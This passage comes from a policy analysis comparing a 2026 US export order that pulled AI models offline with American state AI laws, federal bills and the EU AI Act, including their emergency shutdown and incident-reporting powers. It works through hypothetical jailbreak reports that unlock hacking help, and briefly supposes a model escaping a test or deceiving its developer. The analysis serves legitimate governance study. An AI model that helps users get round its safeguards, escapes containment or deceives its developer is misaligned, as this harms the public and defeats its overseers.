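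| Does a refusal come with reasons? | The applicant has a right to know them | The order has no provision for this | No published rules |
| What if the developer goes ahead anyway? | Fines and possibly prison | The order has no penalty | No announced penalty, but Commerce had acted against Anthropic two weeks earlier |

"Pressure" may describe what happened to GPT-5.6 better than "licensing" does. A license applicant has to get permission, but can read the rules and is entitled to an explanation. OpenAI had no formal duty to ask for permission, but it also had no published criteria to meet, so the absence of licensing is not entirely good for developers. For companies that wanted the model in June and were not among the 20 partners, the effect was the same as if OpenAI had needed a license.

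The arrangement could also be abused in ways that outsiders would struggle to detect. Conner imagines the administration giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. He has no evidence that anything like this has happened. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to grant that power openly, with disclosure and court review.

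#### What would settle it

The clearest test of whether the review is voluntary would be for a leading developer to decline it, or to release a model to partners whom officials had rejected. If the government did nothing, the White House's account would be much more plausible. If Commerce responded with an is-informed letter that cited no new danger, Conner would have been right. As long as every developer goes along, outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are cooperating willingly or out of fear.

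Documents could help even without a refusal. The framework might explain what happens when a developer says no. The messages between the White House and OpenAI in June would show whether anyone mentioned export controls or told the company it was free to launch as planned. For frontier models released since August, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the useful records are the launch dates and partners that each company first proposed. If officials often disagreed with those plans and the companies sometimes went ahead anyway, the review is voluntary. If the companies always gave way, the answer would depend largely on whether officials had persuaded them that a model was dangerous or had reminded them of what happened to Fable 5.

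## How do American AI statutes differ from an export order?

US state AI statutes require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but none lets an official stop a release because the model is dangerous. The June 12 export order, by contrast, took two models offline within hours, and the government published neither the letter nor its evidence. Several bills in Congress would let officials block a model and set rules for doing so, but none had become law by early December 2026.

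### What the state laws require

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports about their models, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who report safety violations.

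New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take much the same approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers of frontier models do business nationwide.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
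| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones |
| What they publish | Safety framework; a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus audit results |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | A separate maximum for repeat violations |
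| Can the state stop a release as too dangerous? | No | No | No |

Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, a large developer decides for itself which abilities would make a model a catastrophic risk and what it will do about them, and publishes these decisions in its framework. When it releases a new model, it also publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, it normally sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

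The state attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its own framework. For example, if a company's framework promises that no model will go on sale until its safeguards pass a certain test, and the company releases one that failed, it could owe up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a small fine for a company with billions in revenue, and the model could stay online.

New York forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly covers the company's addresses, owners and contact people, and the fine for not filing one is $1,000 a day. Unlike a licensing rule, that section doesn't let officials reject a filing because the model is too good at hacking.

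The act's definitions also leave out much of what worried officials in June. New York counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury." A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the weights of Mythos 5 without creating a reportable incident, although export-control officials would consider the theft itself a disaster. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not with hacking. It covers cyberattacks only when the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs a jailbroken model step by step probably falls outside it.

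Illinois goes further than the other states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditor checks whether the company has complied with its obligations. This is useful, but a company can comply fully with a weak framework. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins.

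### How the federal bills would block a model

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*.

The July version had three tiers. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to report on its new models and on critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a framework and hire an auditor to check that they followed it. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. That body would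 judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The bill would also create an emergency power. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order suspending or restricting it. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
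2. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
3. Every order states its basis and what would end it. The Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the risk has passed, and must send each order to Congress.
4. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and on to the appeals court.

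The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a high standard. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It defines "imminent" as present or impending. Unlike New York's law, the bill expressly includes help with a cyberweapon.

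Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main federal proposals because it sets no binding safety standards. The July version would have displaced the three state laws, but the revised one leaves stronger state laws in place. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the earlier discussion draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws made it worse than no law.

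#### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. As in FRONTIER, independent verification organizations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, which is officially voluntary. Under a license requirement, developers would at least know that they needed permission.

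Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and then a discussion draft. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or sold them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities.

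*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That authority would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model without the evaluators and standards that are supposed to inform the decision.

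A narrower bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would put a different department, Homeland Security, in charge. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Developers would have to keep the technical means to slow down or shut off their models.

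#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has also circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. A company spokesperson stressed that the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026).

Blocking a model would be much harder under the draft than under the other proposals. Commerce would have to petition a federal court and, according to The Next Web, show an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group,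 objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model online.

### A jailbreak report on the third day

Suppose that three days after a company releases a model, outside researchers send the company and the Commerce Department a credible report of a jailbreak that lets ordinary users get help with hacking that the safeguards should block. Nobody is known to have used the jailbreak in an attack yet. The company is large enough for all of these laws to apply, and the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. California's and New York's laws and the July FRONTIER bill would not cover a model below that threshold, even if it were just as good at hacking.

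Under New York's law, the company would probably not have to report the jailbreak, since no one has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. It would have to follow its own framework, which might call for a quick fix, and it could not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an attacker later used the jailbreak to cause a catastrophe that met the act's definition, the company would have 72 hours to tell the state. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Even then, no state official could order the model offline under this law.

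The July version of FRONTIER would allow a much faster response. The company's verification organization would have access to the company's records at any time and would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary does not seem to need this referral and could issue a provisional order the same day.

The jailbreak that Amazon found might not have met the standard. The minor flaws that Anthropic described are far from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. David Sacks's description of a cyberweapon comes closer, but the Secretary would still have had to explain what single incident the government feared.

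Under the July bill, help with a cyberweapon counts only if it "is not publicly available." Anthropic could also have made a good argument from those words in June, since its tests suggested that other public models gave the same help. But the bill's separate exclusion for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). Commerce could reply that Congress did not want developers to defend their own models by pointing to other developers' models.

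Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would already know the model when the jailbreak report arrived. They could try the jailbreak themselves and advise the Secretary on whether to halt the model. This seems to be the draft's biggest practical advantage, since in June officials had about a day to judge Amazon's finding. However, this advantage would not be available during the first 18 months.

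MONITOR would move the main decision to before the release. By the third day, officials would be reconsidering a model they had already approved. Approval might not have prevented the June dispute, because safeguards can pass every test and still fail when many more people attack them.

Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to go to a judge. Courts can hear an emergency request within a day or so, but Commerce would need its evidence ready. In June, it would presumably have had Amazon's report and whatever intelligence it could show a court about Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic could have responded with its own tests. If the judge had been unsure, the model would probably have stayed online.

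| | Who can take the model down | On what grounds | How soon | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 letter | Secretary of Commerce | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Same day | Apply for a license, ask BIS to reconsider, or sue on narrow grounds |
| State laws | No one; attorneys general can seek fines | Breach of reporting duties or of the company's own framework | Only after a lawsuit | Defend itself in court |
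| FRONTIER, July version | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Same day if urgent | Expedited hearing, then court |
| SAFE AI draft | Secretary of Commerce | Serious and immediate danger, in a sponsor's words | Quickly in an emergency | Sponsors promise due process |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | When the judge rules | Argue its case before the judge |

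A statute with an emergency power could therefore shut down a model as quickly as the export letter did, and perhaps as mistakenly. A provisional order under the July bill could last 45 days, longer than the 18 days Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5. But the company would know on the first day what officials were worried about and what it had to do to restore access. If the company disagreed with the officials, the Secretary would have to prove the case at a hearing.

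### Foreign users and foreign spies

An ordinary statute can also cut off foreign users, so export law's advantage in dealing with them is smaller than it looks. The July bill covers models that a developer makes available in "interstate or foreign commerce." If the Secretary suspended a model, the company would have to switch it off for users in the United States and abroad, and nobody would need to decide whether using a model over the internet is an export.

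Export law, at least in principle, allows an order that doesn't affect the bank. Commerce could restrict customers in Russia and let Americans keep using the model. That failed in June, but it might work with a narrower order, or with a company that has better records of its users' nationality. The July bill also lets the Secretary restrict a model without suspending it, so a similar order might be possible under that bill.

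The government's best argument for keeping the export power is that it covers harm that builds up slowly. Suppose an intelligence service uses Mythos 5 to break quietly into hundreds of networks over several years. It might steal a great deal without causing any one incident that kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion in property. A law written for catastrophes would not clearly let officials act, but export controls are meant in large part to keep foreign militaries from gaining such an advantage. On this view, Congress should keep both powers because they address different dangers.

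If Congress passed the July bill and left export orders unchanged, a future Secretary of Commerce could avoid the bill's hearing and 45-day limit by sending another export letter. The bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but Commerce's June letter relied on a different ground, diversion to military intelligence, which a future letter could also use. Congress could prevent this by requiring similar time limits and hearings for export orders that cut off a whole model. It could add these requirements to the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over foreign use.

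A statute would also make it harder to single out one company. In June, no one outside the government could see how officials had distinguished Mythos from other capable models. Under the July bill, the same definition of catastrophic risk would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. Two Secretaries might still judge the same jailbreak differently, but a company that received an order could check whether its rivals had received similar ones.

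Rozenshtein reached much the same conclusion three days after the letter. He argued that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off as national security assets, Congress needs to supply "meaningful standards and a defined process."

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for such a power shortly before Commerce used export law against his company. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions."

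Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture."

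Regulatory capture is an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. People usually worry that large companies ask for expensive rules because they can afford them and new competitors can't. Anthropic already employs people to test its models and write safety reports, so a law requiring every company to do the same would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a start-up.

The leaked draft is the best evidence for Sacks's side. Under it, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or decide what counted as a safe model. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The draft would also override the three state laws on frontier models. Hashim therefore thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns, though he says the draft has good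 provisions on company security. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

This seems a fair criticism of the leaked draft, but it fits Amodei's November plan less well. The waiting period would delay companies that are about to build something much stronger, and those include Anthropic but few start-ups. Congress can also decide in the law who pays for compliance. In the July version of FRONTIER, only companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to pay for a verification organization, so small rivals would not.

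A different kind of capture may be harder to avoid. Evaluators have a reason to be lenient if the developers they evaluate choose and pay them. To counter this, the July bill would require verification organizations to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding sources, and Congress's auditors would report on the problem every year. The SAFE AI draft would instead use government evaluators, who don't need developers' fees, though some may later want jobs at the companies they test.

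## How does the EU AI Act differ from an export order?

The EU AI Act sets safety rules for models that companies offer in Europe, wherever the companies are based. An export order restricts which people and countries may receive a model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. The Commission would normally have to take more steps than the US Commerce Department did in June, and its demand would not legally affect users in Ohio or Toronto.

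The EU also has an export law, the Dual-Use Regulation. It covers software sent over the internet, but its control list has no entry for model weights. National governments issue nearly all the licenses.

### What developers have to do

The Act has a chapter on "general-purpose" models, which can competently do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Claude and GPT are examples. Under the Council of the EU's text of the Act, every provider of such a model has to:

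- keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- tell companies that build on the model enough about its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the model's training data.

An American provider must also appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

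#### Models with systemic risk

Providers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission's *Article 51* still gave that number as of July 27, 2026. According to the Commission's explanation of the threshold, training such a model costs tens of millions.

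The European threshold is a tenth of the one in the American laws and the 2025 export rule. The hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens is just under the American threshold but almost ten times the European one.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the test for systemic risk, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. A fairly small model that is unusually good at hacking could therefore come under the EU's stricter rules, even though California's and New York's would not cover it.

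The provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate it, which includes attacking its safeguards to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against hackers.

These duties also apply to open-weight models. A developer that publishes its weights under an open-source license is exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. American export law, by contrast, generally stops applying once the weights are public. Neither the Commission nor BIS could recall copies that had already been downloaded.

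#### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how to test a model or how much risk is too much. Much of that detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks they consider acceptable, and give the AI Office a report on each new model. If a risk turns out to be unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead or keep the model off the market.

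The EU AI Act resembles the American state laws in that the company largely sets its own standard. But if the AI Office doubts the company's conclusions, it can test the model itself, which no state official has the power to do under New York's law.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists them as 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter for most harms. The Code is stricter than New York about stolen weights, which a company must report within five days even if nobody has been hurt. To encourage reporting, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the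 EU AI Act*.

Companies don't have to sign the Code of Practice. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider can show compliance in other ways. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still meet all its duties under the Act, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

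### How the Commission could take a model off the market

The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office does the work. A case would probably go through these stages:

1. **Dialogue.** The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice." It had held them with developers for a year before it could enforce anything.
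2. **Request for information.** The Commission asks for documents or other information. It has to give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for misleading answers.
3. **Evaluation.** If the information is not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can request access through an API or ask for source code, and it can appoint outside experts. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this step by sending a formal alert about a concrete risk.
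4. **Measures.** The Commission can request that the provider reduce a risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. **Fines.** A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds access or ignores a requested measure can owe up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far above New York's fines.

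Although worded as requests, the measures in the fourth step are close to orders because the Commission can fine a company for ignoring them. A fine takes time, however, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond, and the model could stay online in the meantime. The Act mentions periodic penalty payments for model providers but does not clearly authorize them. The criminal penalties behind the June letter put much more immediate pressure on Anthropic.

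It is less clear how much evidence the Commission needs before it asks for a withdrawal. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern." The clause on withdrawal lacks this condition and is subject only to the general test that a measure be "necessary and appropriate." A company could argue that the harshest measure cannot need less evidence than a milder one. The Commission could reply that an evaluation takes weeks and that legislators left the condition out so that it could act in an emergency. Both readings seem possible, and a court may eventually have to decide between them.

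The Act also applies procedural rights from an EU regulation on product checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before taking it. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the company afterward. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. American courts would have examined the June order on much narrower grounds.

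The Act allows a settlement too. If a provider offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the provider's commitments legally binding and close the case. Lutnick's June 30 letter also relied on commitments but left the case open.

#### What has applied since August 2026

Providers have had to follow the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, though those with models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until August 2, 2026. In June, the AI Office could have discussed the Fable 5 jailbreak with Anthropic, but it could not have ordered the company to do anything.

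The EU amended the Act just before that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in some medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay or weaken the powers over general-purpose models, but it made two relevant changes.

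The Commission used to be able to give a code of practice "general validity" throughout the EU through a formal legal act. Under the regulation amending the AI Act, it now only assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. According to the regulation's introduction, the reason is that such codes have "limited legal effect" anyway.

The other gives the AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chat app. For these systems, the Office can inspect offices in the EU, order access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It can use these powers to enforce the Act's rules on systems, which include bans on certain uses and a requirement that companies label AI-generated content. The powers would probably not help much with a hacking jailbreak, but they would be useful against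 an app that generates sexual images of real people without consent. The EU's ban on such apps applies from December 2, 2026.

The Commission seems not to have fined a model's provider or ordered a withdrawal under the AI Act in any public case so far. Its best-known chatbot investigation, opened in January 2026 over sexualized images from X's Grok tool, is under the Digital Services Act instead, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This is not surprising after four months, especially as the Commission prefers to start by talking with providers.

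It may also reflect a shortage of staff. The AI Office's power to test frontier models is of little use without enough people to do so quickly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organization, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus entitles the office to "adequate resources," but only within the normal budget process, so those resources are not guaranteed.

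### Selling a model and sending it abroad

The Act applies when a company first offers a model on the EU market, whether for money or free. The nationality of the company or the user makes no difference. If the Commission had Fable 5 withdrawn in the EU, an American student in Paris would lose access, while a French engineer in California could keep using it.

An EU order to withdraw a model is much easier for a company to follow than the June order, because it depends on where users are and not on their immigration status. Anthropic could therefore comply without switching off the model for the rest of the world. Some people would get around the withdrawal with software that disguises their location.

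The Act also leaves national security to the member states. It does not apply to AI systems that people use *exclusively* for military, defense or national security purposes. If the French army used a version of Mythos 5 only to protect its own networks, the Act would not cover that version. A model on general sale is not exempt just because some soldiers or spies also use it.

The exclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the definition of systemic risk includes harm to "public security." The Commission can therefore act if a jailbroken model would help criminals or foreign spies shut down hospitals across Europe. But the Act does not let the Commission decide that a friendly country may have a model and a hostile one may not. Suppose Anthropic sold Mythos 5 only to customers in Asia, one of them a front for a foreign intelligence service. Such a sale would be among an export-control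 official's greatest worries, but the Act would not cover it because it would not put the model on the EU market.

Of the Act's requirements, the duty to protect a model against hackers is the closest to the purpose of export controls. It makes the weights harder for a foreign government to steal, but it does not stop a foreign government from buying access honestly.

The Commission might be able to create something like Annex A, because it can ask a provider to "restrict" a model as well as withdraw it. If a provider offered to keep the model available only to hospitals, power companies and security firms, the Commission could make that promise binding. The result would be an access list, but one based on a safety finding and limited to the EU. Nothing in the Act suggests that the Commission should pick the names itself.

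The Act also generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, although the duties for systemic-risk models mention risks that arise during development. A developer in San Francisco whose unreleased model escaped from a test could plausibly argue that the Commission had no authority over the incident.

### The EU's own export controls

Regulation (EU) 2021/821, usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, is the closest European equivalent of the EAR.

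If a developer in Paris sends its model's weights to a customer in Toronto, that is an export, because the regulation covers sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU. The definition also includes "making available in an electronic form" to people outside the EU, so the developer would also be exporting the weights if it put them on a server from which the Canadian customer could download them.

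This wording is probably best read as covering only cases where the customer can get the software or technology itself, not just use it. A lawyer could still argue that remote use is an export because a chat page makes the model available in electronic form, and the wording seems to support that argument better than the American definition of release does. The question matters little in practice as long as the weights need no license.

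The EU's dual-use regulation does not currently require a license to export AI models in most cases. It requires one for items on its control list, Annex I, which the EU bases mostly on agreements between exporting countries. A 2025 update added quantum computers and some equipment for making advanced chips, but the list has no entry for model weights. It does include technology for developing intrusion software, but that entry comes from the same international agreement as the US entry and seems just as poor a fit for a general-purpose model.

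Even for most listed items, the developer in Paris could usually export to Canada, the United States, Japan, Britain and a few other countries under a standing EU-wide authorization. An EU control on weights could follow the same pattern.

National authorities decide on almost all other licenses, so the developer would apply to the French government, and a German company would apply to the German government. A license from one member state is valid throughout the EU. Lutnick ordered a particular company to stop exporting, which the Commission cannot do.

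#### Controls on unlisted items

A national authority can, however, send something similar to an is-informed letter. It can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a license because the item may be intended for certain uses, including weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under an arms embargo. "Military end-use" here roughly means making the item part of a weapon or using it to make or maintain one. A spy's use of a model to break into a bank does not fit that definition, so a French official would have the same difficulty that Lutnick had with section 744.22.

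Another provision covers unlisted tools for governments that violate human rights, but only if the tools are specially designed for covert surveillance. A general-purpose model would not seem to qualify.

The broadest option is Article 9, which lets a member state require licenses for unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. France could use it to control exports of the weights of models with advanced hacking abilities. France would have to notify the Commission and the other member states and give precise reasons, and the Commission would publish the measure. Other member states might not follow, so a French developer's rival elsewhere in the EU could still export a similar model.

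The regulation has no general deemed-export rule, so a Canadian engineer who lives in Paris and works on the weights there has not received an export. A limited rule covers technical assistance to visitors from outside the EU, but it concerns listed items and the same dangerous uses. European developers could therefore keep their foreign researchers even if the EU added weights to its list.

### The jailbreak report, under the Act

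Suppose the jailbreak report from the American example reaches the company and the AI Office in December 2026, three days after the model's release in the EU. Again, nobody is known to have used the jailbreak in an attack.

The jailbreak is probably not a "serious incident," which must have led, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The company would still have to act, because its duty to reduce systemic risks continues after release. If it has signed the Code, it would probably also have to update its report on the model, since the jailbreak undermines its explanation of why the risk was acceptable.

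The AI Office would already know about the model, because the company had to notify it, often before the release. It could call the company and send a formal request for information the same day. Testing the jailbreak would take longer, because the Office must consult the board of member states and arrange access. If the company cooperated, an informal test might take a few days.

A company that builds on the model, such as a Polish maker of hospital software, could also file a complaint through the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* if it thought the provider had broken its duties. Customers had no comparable channel during the June dispute, though the European one would not help a customer who objected to the government taking the model away.

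The Commission could demand a fix under the formal procedure only if an evaluation showed a serious systemic risk. The company would have a strong argument that the danger does not meet the definition, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could do the same thing in Anthropic's tests, so the danger does not seem specific to advanced models. The Commission could answer that one report does not show everything the technique might unlock.

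The most likely outcome is a settlement. The company would offer to train a new classifier, as Anthropic did in June, and the Commission might make that promise binding. The model would probably stay online while the company worked on the classifier. For a jailbreak as limited as Anthropic said this one was, that seems better than shutting everyone out for 18 days. If the jailbreak instead opened up Mythos 5's full abilities, attackers could do great harm while the model stayed online, and the Commission's best option would be an urgent withdrawal request, though its legal basis would be uncertain.

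Even after an urgent request, the model could keep running outside the EU. An attacker in Toronto could still use the jailbreak against a hospital in Warsaw, unless the company chose to fix or withdraw the model everywhere. The company probably would fix it everywhere, since developers usually run the same model and safeguards worldwide.

### The three instruments compared

The American column covers the state laws of California, New York and Illinois.

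| | June 12 export order | American state statutes | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | ECRA and the EAR, through a private letter | Laws passed by state legislatures | An EU regulation that applies directly in every member state |
| Trigger | Officials' finding that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models | Developing or releasing a frontier model; a critical safety incident | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; more duties above 10^25 operations or after designation |
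| Persons covered | One developer, and every foreign person as a possible recipient | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | All providers on the EU market, wherever they are based |
| Speed | Same day | Reports within days; fines only after a lawsuit | Probably weeks; possibly faster in an emergency |
| Published standard | None for the order | The statute and each company's own framework | The Act, plus a voluntary Code of Practice |
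| Power to stop a release | Yes for foreign persons; in practice, for everyone | None on safety grounds; bills in Congress would add one | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| Review | Request to BIS, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds | Ordinary defense in court | A hearing, normally in advance, then the EU's courts |
| Effect abroad | Users worldwide lost access | No direct effect on foreign users' access | No direct effect outside the EU |

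## Do export controls on models reduce the danger, and what do they cost?

The June 2026 order probably did little to reduce the danger from AI-assisted hacking, because other models could produce the results that alarmed officials. A similar order might do more good if a jailbreak unlocked abilities that no other model had. Most of the harm in June was to people who posed no threat and to the reputation of American AI companies as reliable suppliers.

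### What 18 days can show

The episode shows that the government can take a leading model offline in an evening, and that a developer will make promises to get it back. It is poor evidence about safety, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with the models in those 18 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had heard of no worrying jailbreak that "led to a harmful result," but an intelligence service that found a good jailbreak would be unlikely to report it.

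The 18-day pause was also short compared with the pace of the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it grows by about 9 percent in 18 days. Eighteen days is long enough to fix one flaw in a model's safeguards, but too short to make much progress in securing the world's software.

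Nor can 18 days show whether foreign customers would leave for good, because large organizations usually take longer than that to change suppliers.

### Did the benefits require an export order?

The clearest benefit of the export controls was speed. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico the administration turned to export controls only as "a last resort," after spending hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. If the official's account is right, only legal compulsion would have stopped the model that day, and no American AI statute provided for it.

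The stop did not have to cover everything, though. Fable 5 already passed risky requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic decides how cautious its classifiers are, so it could perhaps have set them to block far more coding requests for a few days. That would have disrupted programmers' work without affecting people who use the model for tasks like translating a letter.

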